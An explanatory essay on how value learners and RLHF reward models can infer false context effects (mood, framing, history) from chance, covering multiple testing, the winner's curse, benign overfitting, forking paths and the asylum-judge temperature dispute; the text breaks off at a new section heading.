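# False context effects in learned human preferences: when value learners read mood, framing and history into chance

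## What is a context-dependent preference, and when is one spurious?

Value learning is the attempt to have a machine infer what people want from what they do, such as which of two options they pick, how they rate a film, or where they step in to correct a robot. It is appealing because specifying an AI system's behaviour by hand is hard. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on AI safety, argues that people are unlikely to write a good specification just by thinking hard about it, since even small errors can lead to bad results. It contrasts this with machine learning, which is good at using data to narrow down a vast space of hypotheses. The most ambitious version of value learning would recover an explicit utility function, a numerical account of what humans care about, for an AI system to maximise.

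Working systems are built for more modest goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of fitting chatbots to human preferences, people compare pairs of answers. Developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. A music service that learns from skipped songs does something similar. The term "value learner" covers all of these systems.

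People want different things at different moments, and a value learner can record a good deal about each moment. A context feature is a recorded fact about the situation of a choice rather than about the options, such as the person's mood, the wording of the question, what came before, or the time of day. A context effect is a change in what the person prefers between the same options when a context feature changes. Some context effects are real, but a value learner that searches many features can also find context effects in a person who has none.

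### A choice model with room for context

Many value learners rest on some version of one formula. Give each option a utility, a number for how much the person values it. The probability that the person picks option A over option B is then a logistic function of the difference between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B)))

If the utilities are equal, the person picks A half the time. A difference of 1 in A's favour raises that to about 73%, and a difference of 2 to about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten to both utilities changes nothing. Train (2009), in *Logit*, traces the formula to work by R. Duncan Luce in 1959 and credits the economist Daniel McFadden with completing the analysis behind it in 1974. Machine learning researchers call this formula the Bradley–Terry model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training a reward model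 amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. It adds that using the model does not imply that human values are literally a single number or literally logistic. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) warns that real preferences may not have the structure the formula assumes.

To let the situation matter, write c = 1 when some context feature is present and c = 0 when it is absent, and let the difference in utility depend on it:

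u(A) − u(B) = d + b·c

Here d is the difference when the feature is absent, and b, the context effect, is how much the feature shifts it. Suppose d is 0.4 and b is −0.8. The person then picks A about 60% of the time without the feature and about 40% with it. If a person's preference does not depend on the feature, b is exactly zero. Each additional feature adds one such term to the formula.

Some invented examples show what c might stand for. A user who normally prefers a full explanation to a summary wants the summary when tired (mood). A shopper prefers mince to chicken when the mince is labelled "80% lean", but prefers chicken when the mince is labelled "20% fat" (framing). A listener who usually plays jazz picks a podcast after two hours of jazz (history).

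Economists have formally distinguished options from context. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) pair each set of alternatives with a "frame", meaning observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects the choice. Bernheim and Rangel likewise split a choice situation into the objects a person can choose from and a set of "ancillary conditions". The distinction is sometimes hard to apply. Someone who takes the bus because it is raining may have the same tastes as before, since walking in the rain is a different option from walking in dry weather.

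Work on language models defines context more broadly, to include who the user is and what they are trying to do. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, point out that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. They built a synthetic dataset of more than 20,000 paired examples in which the preference between the same two answers reverses when the context changes. In robotics, *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) models context as changing how much a particular feature of the outcome counts. Both designs are sensible and let a learner represent context effects, but only data about a particular person can show whether that person has a particular context effect.

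### Changing the ranking, or only the ratings

A context effect, in the sense used here, is an interaction, in which the context changes how someone rates one option relative to the other. A good mood can make someone rate everything more highly, but statisticians would call that a main effect, which is a change in the overall level.

A user might give short answers 3 stars and long answers 4 on an ordinary day, then 4 and 5 on a cheerful day. Both ratings have gone up by a star, so the user still prefers long answers by the same margin. If the ratings on a tired day are 4 and 3, the ranking has flipped, and a system meant to please this user should behave differently on tired days. The margin can also shrink or grow while the favourite stays the same. That is an interaction too (b is not zero), but it matters less for a system that only has to pick one answer.

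If cheerfulness adds the same amount m to the utility of both options, m cancels out when one utility is subtracted from the other. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a set of teaching notes, uses sex as an example. Choice data can show whether men lean towards a particular option, but not whether men are happier than women. The documentation for the statistics package Stata explains that a fact about the case, rather than the options, therefore needs a separate coefficient for every option except one, which serves as the baseline. With two options, that leaves a single coefficient, b.

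Comparisons made on the spot therefore prevent one mistake that a value learner can make with ratings. If the user above had rated short answers only on cheerful days and long answers only on ordinary ones, the log would show 4 stars for each, and the learner would infer that the user had no preference, when in fact they reliably prefer long answers.

Even in comparisons, a context feature can change how erratic a person's choices are without changing what the person prefers. *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews considerable evidence that the random part of choice is unlikely to be constant, either between people or within one person over time. So if a user picks the long answer 80% of the time when rested and 60% when tired, tiredness may have weakened the preference or made the user careless. Choices between one pair of options cannot separate these two explanations. A fall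 from 80% to 40% suggests that the preference itself changed, because carelessness alone moves choices towards 50% but not past it.

### Noise depends on what the observer can see

A formula with a random element can absorb whatever context it leaves out, but recording context can help explain choices that look random. Train, in *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation*, treats each choice as fully determined by factors the researcher can see and factors the researcher can't. The choice looks random only because some of those factors are hidden. If the hidden factors follow a logistic distribution, the logistic formula gives the probability of each choice. TFResource's *Utility-based Choice Theory*, a course for transport planners, gives the example of a commuter who drives on some days and takes the train on others. The commuter may seem inconsistent when the real reason is that visitors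 are staying or someone else in the family needs a lift.

Observing more of those factors can make forecasts much more accurate. In the early 1970s McFadden forecast ridership on BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco, by modelling individual travellers and their circumstances rather than total flows between zones. As he recounts in Access Magazine, the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips, while his team predicted 6.3%. The actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. He concedes that the team was to some extent right for the wrong reasons, because it overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how many would take the bus.

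Leaving context out can also distort what a value learner infers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but never reaches the model, such as the day of the week when the model ignores dates. They proved that standard preference learning then ranks options by their average chance of beating the other options, a voting rule known as the Borda count, and that this ranking can differ from one based on average utility. In a talk, Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, gave the example of options that are worth double their average value half the time and nothing the other half. Such an option wins only about half its comparisons against steadier ones, so the learner ranks it below steady options that are worth less on average.

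Hidden context may also explain some of the disagreement among annotators. Pairs of annotators agree on which of two answers is better only about 65% of the time, which Pitis and colleagues attribute largely to unstated context. If so, recording the right feature would explain some of what looks like noise in preference data.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the learner's own ignorance. Adding features tends to reduce aleatoric uncertainty, because cases that looked alike can now be told apart. But it increases epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data. The distinction depends on what the learner records, so changing that can turn one kind into the other.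 *JUCAL* (2026) describes the same tradeoff and adds that extra features make outcomes more predictable on average, but not in every case. For example, a sale that looks almost impossible on the recorded facts can become close to a toss-up once the learner knows the location is a Park Avenue penthouse.

*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that might carry a cup of coffee over someone's laptop until the person pushes it away. The method estimates how well the robot's existing features can explain the push. When the fit is poor, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature, such as distance from the laptop. This is reasonable when a feature is missing, but random pushes would fit just as poorly, and there would be no feature to teach. The researchers also found that adding inputs could make learning harder, because spurious correlations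 among the raw measurements made it "surprisingly difficult" to learn from positions and orientations together. They therefore reported results from one or the other.

### Where spurious effects come from

A context effect is spurious when a value learner infers it but the person's preference does not depend on the contextual feature in question. Spurious effects have three possible sources.

The first is chance. Any finite set of choices will divide a little unevenly across any feature, and a learner can mistake the unevenness for a preference.

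The second is confounding, in which a third factor influences both the context and the choice. A user may ask for short answers when reading on a phone, and may mostly use the phone in the evening. A learner that records the hour but not the device will find that this user "prefers short answers in the evening", although the hour doesn't affect the preference. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes the same problem in robots. When a person's demonstration concerns something outside the robot's set of features, the robot may attribute it to a feature in the set that varies with it. In that study, distance from the person was correlated with distance from the laptop. More demonstrations then make the robot more certain of its explanation.

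The system itself can be the third source. An assistant might assume that a user wants short answers in the evening and start placing the short answer first after six o'clock. If the user tends to accept whatever comes first, the evening log fills with short answers, which is a real pattern but one the assistant created.

Suppose that an assistant has logged 200 choices by one user, Maya, each between a short answer and a long one. With each choice it has stored 30 yes/no context features, such as whether she seemed tired, whether it was evening, whether her question was phrased as a request for help, and whether her last session ended abruptly. Suppose we also know that Maya picks the short answer half the time whatever the context, so d and all 30 b's in the formula are zero. She may be indifferent, or she may have reasons for each choice that are unrelated to any of the stored features,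 and the log would look the same in either case.

The assistant does not know any of this, so it has to estimate the b's, and the estimates will not be exactly zero. Suppose Maya took the short answer in 57 of 100 evening choices and in 43 of the other 100. The fitted value of b for "evening" is then about 0.56, though the true value is 0. A gap of that size could arise by chance in any of the thirty features.

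*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) proposes a lookup table that records the best prediction for every combination of features. In principle, this shows the best that any model using those features could do. For Maya, that limit is no better than a coin toss. But Liang (2025) notes in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that the table needs many observations of each combination, so it suits laboratory data far better than everyday records. Thirty yes/no features allow more than a billion combinations, and the assistant has only 200 observed choices.

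Two of the three sources are absent from Maya's log. Nothing that drives her choices is also correlated with the features, so there is no confounding, and the assistant has only watched her so far. Any context effect it finds in her choices is due to chance.

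## Why does observing more about a person produce more false context effects?

Each feature that Maya's assistant records gives it another way to divide the same 200 choices into groups. As the number of ways grows, the largest difference between groups that arises by chance tends to grow too.

### From one feature to 435 pairs

Suppose the feature "evening" splits the log into two halves of 100 choices each. If a short answer scores 1, a long one scores 0, and each choice is a coin toss, a single score has a standard deviation of 0.5. The share of short answers in each half then has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.5/√100 = 0.05. The difference between the two shares has a standard error of √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071, or about 7 percentage points.

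The usual test of statistical significance flags a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors, which chance alone produces about 5% of the time. Here that means a gap of about 14 points. Maya's evening gap of 14 points, 57% against 43%, just passes the test.

With 30 irrelevant features, the assistant has 30 chances to make this mistake. If the features are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, and the average number of false findings is 1.5. Chance alone will typically make the largest of the 30 gaps about 16 points, which is larger than Maya's evening effect.

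The assistant might also look for combinations of features. Perhaps Maya wants short answers when it is evening and she is tired, but not when only one of these is true. To check, the assistant can compare the choices made when both features are present or both are absent with the choices made when only one is present. Thirty features form 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, and 5% of 435 is about 22 more false findings. Sixty features form 1,770 pairs, which would give about 89 false findings.

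Real context features are often correlated. For example, people tend to be tired in the evening. Correlation doesn't change the average number of false findings, but it makes them more likely to occur together. The chance of finding at least one is then below 79%, but when "evening" passes the test by chance, "tired" may well pass too, and the two findings will seem to support each other.

Collecting more choices does not make false findings rarer either. With 20,000 choices, a gap of only 1.4 points would pass the test, and 30 irrelevant features would still produce at least one false finding 79% of the time. But the false effects would be much smaller, so they would do less harm.

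### Why the effects that pass look so large

Now suppose Maya does have a context effect and is 3 points more likely to choose the short answer in the evening. The gap in the log must still be about 14 points for the effect to pass, so any estimate that passes is more than four times the true effect.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. In *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved that the exaggeration gets worse as a test's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, falls. By their formula, the estimates of Maya's 3-point effect that pass the test would average about 17 points, nearly six times the true value. Only about 7% of logs like hers would produce an estimate that passes, and one in eight of those estimates would point the wrong way. The usual 95% confidence interval would contain the true value for only about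 53% of the estimates that pass.

A sample that sounds large can have the same problem. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, re-examined a survey of 2,972 people in which 56% of the most attractive parents' first-born children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-point gap was statistically significant, but earlier research on sex ratios suggested that any true difference was well under 1 point. They calculated that even if the true difference were a full point, a significant result would have a 19% chance of having the wrong sign and would exaggerate the difference about eightfold on average.

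A stricter test produces fewer false findings, but the real effects that pass it are more exaggerated. To keep the chance of any false finding among 30 features near 5%, the assistant could require a gap of about 22 points. A real 3-point effect could then pass only if it appeared more than seven times as large in the log.

At the ordinary threshold, false effects can also easily outnumber small real ones. If three of the 30 features had true 3-point effects and the other 27 had none, the assistant would find, on average, about 0.2 real effects and 1.35 false ones.

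### When splitting the data helps

The assistant may only need to predict what Maya will choose, not test for significance. It can pool all her choices and use one overall share, or split them by context and use a separate share for evenings. Let n be the number of choices, divided equally between the two contexts, s the standard deviation of a single choice, and d the true difference between the contexts.

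If the assistant pools, its prediction sits midway between the two true shares, so it is off by d/2 in each context. That systematic error is the bias, and it contributes d²/4 to the squared error. The random error, or variance, adds s²/n:

squared error when pooling = d²/4 + s²/n

If it splits, there is no bias, but each share rests on only n/2 choices, which doubles the variance:

squared error when splitting = 2s²/n

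Splitting therefore predicts better only when d²/4 exceeds s²/n, that is, when d exceeds 2s/√n. For Maya, this threshold is 2 × 0.5/√200 = 0.071, or about 7 points. The threshold is also the standard error of the measured difference, so splitting helps only when the true difference is larger than the typical error in measuring it.

A model can be more accurate about how someone's preferences work and still predict their choices less well. If the true effect is 3 points, the pooled prediction would typically miss by 3.8 points and the split prediction by 5, so the assistant would predict better by ignoring the effect, even though it is real.

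*To Explain or to Predict?* (Shmueli, 2011) gives the general version of this rule for models with many features. Leaving real features out improves predictions when the data are noisy, the sample is small, the omitted effects are weak, or the features are highly correlated. The paper also describes the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. The winning team tried adding facts such as each film's actors and director, and concluded that they were informative but could not improve a well-tuned model that already had the ratings. These facts describe the options rather than the context, but the lesson is similar.

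Each extra quantity the assistant estimates adds roughly s²/n to its squared error. If it fits all 30 irrelevant features at once, its predictions for Maya will typically miss the true 50% by about 20 points, compared with 3.5 points if it ignores them.

Splitting the choices by combinations of features leaves even less data for each estimate. Five yes/no features define 2⁵ = 32 situations, with about six choices in each. Estimating a separate share for each situation reduces accuracy about as much as estimating 30 single effects and an overall level. In about seven of the 32 situations, Maya will make the same choice at least five times out of six by chance alone. Ten features define 1,024 situations, and more than 800 will contain no choices.

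### Why a context effect needs more data than a preference

A log can be large enough to show what someone prefers overall but far too small to show how that preference varies. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, explains why, using an experiment that tests a treatment on two groups of equal size. The main effect is the treatment's average effect, and the interaction is how much its effect differs between the groups.

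The main effect is estimated by comparing two halves of the sample, while the interaction compares four quarters and has twice the standard error. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect, as when a treatment has an effect of 25 in one group and 15 in the other, for an average of 20 and a difference of 10. The interaction's signal-to-noise ratio is therefore a quarter of the main effect's. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as much data.

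The same arithmetic applies to choices. Suppose another user, Tom, picks the short answer 60% of the time overall, 62.5% in the evening and 57.5% otherwise. His overall lean is 10 points from indifference, and his context effect is 5 points. With 200 choices, the standard errors are about 3.5 points for the lean and 7 for the context effect. The assistant has about an 80% chance of detecting the lean but only a 10% chance of detecting the context effect. It would need about 3,200 choices to have an 80% chance of detecting the context effect, or most of a year's data at ten choices a day.

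If the evening effect itself depended on whether Tom was tired, and that difference was half the size of the evening effect, the assistant would need 16 times as much data again. That is 16 × 16 = 256 times the original data, or 51,200 choices, which would take 14 years at ten a day.

The figure of 16 assumes that the interaction is half the size of the main effect. Gelman points out that if a treatment has an effect of 30 in one group and 10 in the other, the factor is only 4, and if the effects are 40 and 0, the interaction needs no larger a sample than the main effect. So a value learner can find large context effects in modest logs. If a user chose the short answer 60% of the time when rested and 40% when tired, the learner could detect the difference from 200 choices about 80% of the time. Context effects that only adjust a stable preference are much harder to find. Gelman also notes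 that the rule doesn't generally apply to methods that pull noisy estimates towards zero.

### Can a very large model absorb the noise?

Perhaps the assistant could record everything about Maya if a large enough model can fit noise without harming its predictions. Large neural networks can fit every training example perfectly, including the errors in the data, and still predict new cases well, which researchers call benign overfitting. In a related pattern called double descent, a model's error on new data first falls as the model grows, then rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit every example, and then falls again.

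Even a linear model, with no neural network, can generally reproduce all 200 choices in Maya's log, because it has 466 coefficients. There is one for each of the 30 features, one for each of the 435 pairs of features, and one for the overall level.

*From Approximation to Emergence* explains that double descent mostly reflects changes in variance and doesn't contradict the bias–variance decomposition. Beyond the peak in test error, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Training methods that favour small coefficients can spread the noise over many features, so it has little effect on any new prediction.

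*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case, in which the features are independent, follow a bell curve and are all on the same scale. Let γ be the number of features per observation, and B² the combined squared strength of the real effects. When γ is above 1, the squared error, leaving aside the randomness of new choices, is approximately:

B²(1 − 1/γ) + s²/(γ − 1)

Maya has no real context effects, so B² is zero and only the second term matters. The formula is only a rough guide to a log of yes/no features, but it shows the error falling again as the number of features grows. With 465 features, γ is about 2.3, and a typical prediction would miss the true 50% by around 43 points. With 20,000 features, γ is 100 and the typical miss falls to 5 points.

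But the first term shows that if Maya did have real context effects, the model with 20,000 features would miss 99% of their combined squared strength. It avoids false context effects by hardly responding to context at all, which the assistant could do more simply by not recording the features.

For a model to fit noise harmlessly and still learn something, its features need a particular structure. Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, separate a small group of features that carry the signal from a large group that can absorb the noise. Let N be the number of noise-absorbing features and v the variance of each. For the standard method, which picks the smallest coefficients that fit the data, overfitting is benign in their setting when the signal features are far fewer than the observations and

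v·N ≪ n ≪ N

where ≪ means "is much smaller than". The noise-absorbing features must greatly outnumber the choices, yet each must vary so little that their variances add up to much less than the number of choices.

A log of yes/no context features doesn't look like this, because "evening" and "last session ended abruptly" are on the same scale whether or not they matter to Maya. If every feature has a variance of 1, the condition requires N to be both much smaller and much larger than n, which is impossible. A developer could scale down the irrelevant features, but would first have to know which ones they were.

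The structure of the person's preferences matters too. *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) argues that an accurate method should overfit very little when the truth is simple, for example when only a few features matter. Overfitting may be useful when very many features matter. For context effects, this second case would be a person whose preferences depended slightly on almost everything, and 200 choices could not establish that someone's preferences were like this.

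A developer also cannot assume that a safe model stays safe when the assistant starts recording something new. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, studied linear models that combine two sets of inputs, as an assistant might combine mood with history. They proved that overfitting can be benign with either set alone and harmful with both together. The reverse can also happen when the model predicts a yes/no outcome. They identified conditions that guarantee combining inputs is safe for predicting a numerical outcome, but found no such guarantee for yes/no outcomes, such as whether Maya picks the short answer.

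Having only a few inputs can also be a problem. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) proved that when a smooth function passes exactly through noisy data with a fixed number of continuous inputs, its extra error stays above a fixed level however much data the learner collects. This holds for a broad range of smoothness settings.

Repeated situations are another obstacle to benign overfitting. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, shows that benign overfitting depends on new cases differing from the training cases. A model can then reproduce the noise at the points it has seen and behave smoothly everywhere else. If the same inputs come up again, the model repeats the old noise, and its expected squared error is twice the unavoidable minimum, however many parameters it has. Curth warns about continuous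 characteristics recorded as yes/no features, because different situations then look identical. Maya's energy level varies continuously, but the log records only "tired" or "not tired". The full set of 30 features may rarely repeat exactly, but an assistant that uses a handful of them will often meet the same combinations.

Even when all the conditions hold, benign overfitting means that a model predicts well, not that its coefficient for a particular context feature is right. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum $\ell_q$-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (Adamczak, Lecué and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model uses one part of the feature space to estimate the signal and the rest to absorb noise. The coefficients in the noise-absorbing part do not estimate anything. An assistant whose model predicted Maya's choices well could still wrongly read one of those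 coefficients as "Maya prefers short answers on Tuesdays".

These results mostly concern linear models, while the systems people use are neural networks, and it isn't clear that double descent explains their success. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that double descent is no longer expected when developers use common safeguards such as stopping training early, and that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models improve with size.

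Another advantage of large models is that they have learned from many other people. Researchers who build personalised reward models rely on this because they have little data on each user. One experiment in *One Adapts to Any* (2026) allowed 100 or 150 comparisons for each user in the training set and 50 for each new user. *PerSPL* (2026) supplements each user's few comparisons with a large shared pool of unlabelled responses.

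Larger models alone have not solved the problem. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested how well reward models predict individual users' preferences and found little connection between a model's size and its accuracy. In one family, a model with 7 billion parameters beat one with 20 billion in all three domains. Gemini-3-Flash, the best frontier model in the test, scored no higher than 76% in any domain.

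The assistant can learn from other people's data that many users prefer shorter answers in the evening, and that may be a sensible starting point for Maya. But it still has only her 200 choices to judge whether she differs from them, and a 14-point gap in that many choices can easily arise by chance.

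## How do choices about coding mood and framing create findings?

Maya's log labels each moment "tired" or "not tired", but nobody observes tiredness directly. A developer or a program has to infer the label from typing speed, pauses or curt wording, and each way of doing so divides her 200 choices differently. If the definition of "tired" depends on what her choices look like, the assistant can find false context effects more than 5% of the time, even if it tests only one definition.

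### One test that could have been another

*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes how coding choices can create findings in research. Here y is the data and φ is all the decisions about coding, exclusions and comparisons. A researcher who preregisters a study fixes φ in writing before seeing y, then runs one test. A researcher who fishes for results tries many versions of φ and reports the best result. On a forking path, the researcher runs a single test but would have run a different one if the data had come out differently, so φ is itself a function of the data, φ(y).

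In Gelman and Loken's invented example of a context effect, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on a maths problem when it is about health care, and Republicans to do better when it is about the military. Whatever the data look like, one analysis will seem natural. If the pattern appears only among men, the researcher can explain that men are more ideological. If it appears only among women, the explanation may be that women are more sensitive to context. The researcher must also decide who counts as a Democrat on a seven-point scale, and what to do with independents.

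The same could happen with Maya. Suppose half of her choices concern work and half concern her private life. The assistant expects tiredness to matter, and would count as evidence an effect in all her choices, in work choices only, in private choices only, or a difference between the two. If none of her preferences depend on tiredness, at least one of these four comparisons will still be significant at the 5% level about 13% of the time. The assistant might then report only that comparison, as if the chance of a false positive were 5%.

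Gelman (2018), in *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices in analysis*, published a question from an economics student who thought forking paths were just multiple testing. The two problems are closely related, but someone who has run 30 tests can count them and apply a stricter threshold, while a researcher whose choices depended on the data may truthfully report having run only one. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, argues that even a full list of the analyses does not make a p-value valid, because its validity depends on what the researcher would have done with other data. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there is no effect, so it depends on results that could have occurred but didn't.

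Gelman and Loken give evidence that researchers can choose between analyses in practice, though they acknowledge that it may seem unfair to criticise a study for analyses nobody ran. In 2013 the same psychology journal published two similar studies of the menstrual cycle, one about the colour of women's clothes and one about how women planned to vote. The clothing study compared days 6–14 of the cycle with all other days and reported an overall effect. The voting study compared days 7–14 with days 17–25, left out the rest, and reported opposite effects in single and married women.

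The researchers who ran the clothing study replied that they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, based on earlier work. Gelman and Loken accepted this, but answered that one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. For example, the study combined red and pink clothes, but a result for only one of those colours would also have fitted the theory.

### How much a few choices can do

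Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, call these choices "researcher degrees of freedom". To show how much such choices matter, they set out to find evidence for something impossible, that listening to a song makes people younger. They had 20 undergraduates listen to either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track, and then asked for their birth dates. Using real data and a legitimate statistical method that adjusted for the age of each student's father, they found that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

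They also simulated experiments in which no effect existed, starting with 20 people in each group. A researcher who could choose between two outcome measures or their average found a false effect 9.5% of the time. Being free to adjust for gender, or look for an interaction with it, raised the rate from 5% to 11.7%. A researcher who had both of these freedoms, and could also add participants after a first look and drop one of three experimental conditions, found a false effect 60.7% of the time.

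In another simulation, a researcher began with 10 observations in each group, tested again after adding one to each, and stopped at a significant result or at 50 per group. This produced a false effect 22% of the time. An assistant that checks Maya's log after every session and saves a context effect as soon as one is significant is doing much the same thing.

Gelman and Loken came to regret terms such as "fishing" and "researcher degrees of freedom", because these terms suggest that people knowingly try one analysis after another. Researchers who know they didn't do this may then assume that the problem doesn't affect them.

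### The forks in recording a mood

Suppose a developer wants to know whether users prefer short answers when they are tired. Before testing anything, the developer has to make at least five decisions:

| Decision | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Which signal stands for tiredness? | Typing speed; spelling mistakes; long pauses; curt wording |
| Over what window? | The current message; the past hour; the whole day |
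| What is the threshold? | The most extreme 10%, 25% or 50% of readings |
| Which choices count? | All; only those where the user opened both answers; only those the user did not later reverse |
| Which users stay in the data? | Everyone; only those with at least 50 choices |

These options give 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 versions of a single context feature. Many would label the same moments as tired, so together they offer more than one independent chance of a false finding, but far fewer than 216.

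Framing involves similar decisions. A message might count as a request for help if it contains a question mark, if it contains the word "help", or if a language model classifies it that way. "Fix this, please" could be counted or not, depending on the rule. The developer could also leave out doubtful cases.

Combining several signals into one mood score does not remove the problem. Gelman and Loken discuss a study that reported that the link between men's arm measurements and their views on redistributing wealth depended on their socioeconomic status. This is an interaction, like a context effect. Among the American participants, the interaction was not significant on the scale used in the Danish part of the study. It became significant once the researchers removed two questions whose answers correlated poorly with the rest.

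The reasons for removing those questions were sensible, but the decision depended on the sample. Rubin (2017), discussing *The garden of forking paths*, explains that such a rule would keep a question in some samples and drop it in others. A developer follows the same kind of rule when they drop typing speed from a mood score because it doesn't match the other signals in this month's logs.

### Searches that leave no count

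A developer could at least list the 216 versions in the table. When a neural network learns its own features, training determines the coding by adjusting those features until they predict people's choices. In Gelman and Loken's notation, the training process is φ(y). The finished model doesn't record which features it would have learned if people had chosen slightly differently, so there is no obvious number of tests to correct for.

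A language model that describes a user in words has the same problem. Given Maya's log, it might write that she prefers short answers when she is under pressure at work. That description depends on an unstated choice of signal for pressure, window and threshold. If her log had shown the opposite pattern, the model could have written that she prefers full answers under pressure because she has no time for follow-up questions. Both explanations are plausible, so plausibility is little evidence for either. Asking for one explanation instead of thirty would not help, because the model has read the whole log before choosing what to describe.

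One advantage of software over a human researcher is that a developer can rerun it on other data. The developer can shuffle Maya's choices so that they no longer match their contexts, repeat the whole process many times, and count how often the software still reports a context effect. But this count covers only the automated steps, so it leaves out anything the developer changed after seeing the real results.

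### Hot days and asylum judges

A dispute among economists involved many of these choices. Heyes and Saberian (2019), in *Temperature and Decisions*, studied about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. They reported that judges granted 6.55% fewer applications when the outdoor temperature was 10°F higher, a fall of about 1.1 percentage points from a grant rate of 16.4%.

The courts had air conditioning, so it was not obvious how the heat could affect judges. The paper points to known links between temperature, mood and willingness to take risks. An earlier version in Saberian's doctoral thesis, *Essays on Environmental Economics* (Saberian, 2018), cites evidence that people's Twitter posts become more negative above 70°F. The thesis suggests that a hot commute or break might still affect judges once they are in the courtroom, though it does not try to establish the mechanism.

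The study carefully compared warmer days with cooler ones in the same city and calendar month, and adjusted for the judge, the applicant's nationality, the year, other weather and air pollution. The estimate was nearly four times its standard error, so it would have been statistically significant even at a much stricter threshold than the usual one.

The effect also passed many checks. In placebo tests, the researchers replaced the real temperature with one that should not matter. The effect essentially disappeared when they used the weather from one day or 100 days earlier or later, and it faded when they used the most distant weather station instead of the nearest. In robustness tests, the effect remained when they averaged the weather over 24 hours, removed the pollution data, left out winter or California, or excluded the most and least lenient judges. They also found a similar pattern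 in 18,461 parole hearings in California.

Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found errors in the original study's data. Seven courts had weather or pollution readings from the wrong place. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had readings from Arlington, Texas. The study meant to average the weather from 6 a.m. to 4 p.m., when judges were likely to be awake and active, but it used Greenwich time, so the window in Los Angeles ran from about 10 p.m. to 8 a.m. Missing carbon monoxide readings removed all 47,555 cases from 2001. The study also counted cases that applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, 27% of the total, as refusals by the judge.

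Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions"*, accepted several of these corrections but described their main results as "qualitatively unchanged". Their new analysis also left out all Chinese applicants, whom the original had included. The estimates below show how much this mattered:

| Analysis | Cases | Effect of 10°F on grants (percentage points) | Standard error |
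|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2000–04 | 206,924 | −1.07 | 0.27 |
| Spamann: correct places and local time | 202,963 | −0.67 | 0.27 |
| Spamann: also keeps cases with missing pollution data | 248,587 | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Spamann: also counts only decisions by judges | 138,938 | −0.39 | 0.36 |
| Heyes and Saberian's correction, without Chinese applicants | 82,872 | −0.97 | 0.48 |
| The same correction, with Chinese applicants | 109,798 | −0.37 | 0.38 |
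| Spamann: 1990–2019 | 606,754 | +0.30 | 0.13 |

The corrected estimates for 2000–04 are too imprecise to rule out the original effect, but the data for the longer period rule it out and give an estimate with the opposite sign. Spamann did not conclude that heat makes judges more generous, because the most cautious calculation gave a range from −0.01 to 0.82 points, which includes zero.

Heyes and Saberian left out Chinese applicants because many had applied under a special rule for people fleeing coercive population control, such as forced sterilisation. In their reply, they argued that judges assessed these claims by different criteria and on clearer evidence. They also pointed to an annual cap of 1,000 grants, which could delay a case's final resolution.

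David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the dispute and found this unconvincing. In *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)* (2025), he points out that one judge never granted Chinese applicants asylum while another did so 90% of the time, which suggests that judges had plenty of discretion. If they had little, heat should have had almost no effect on these cases, but the reply's method gave a strong positive effect among Chinese applicants alone.

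### What other courts added

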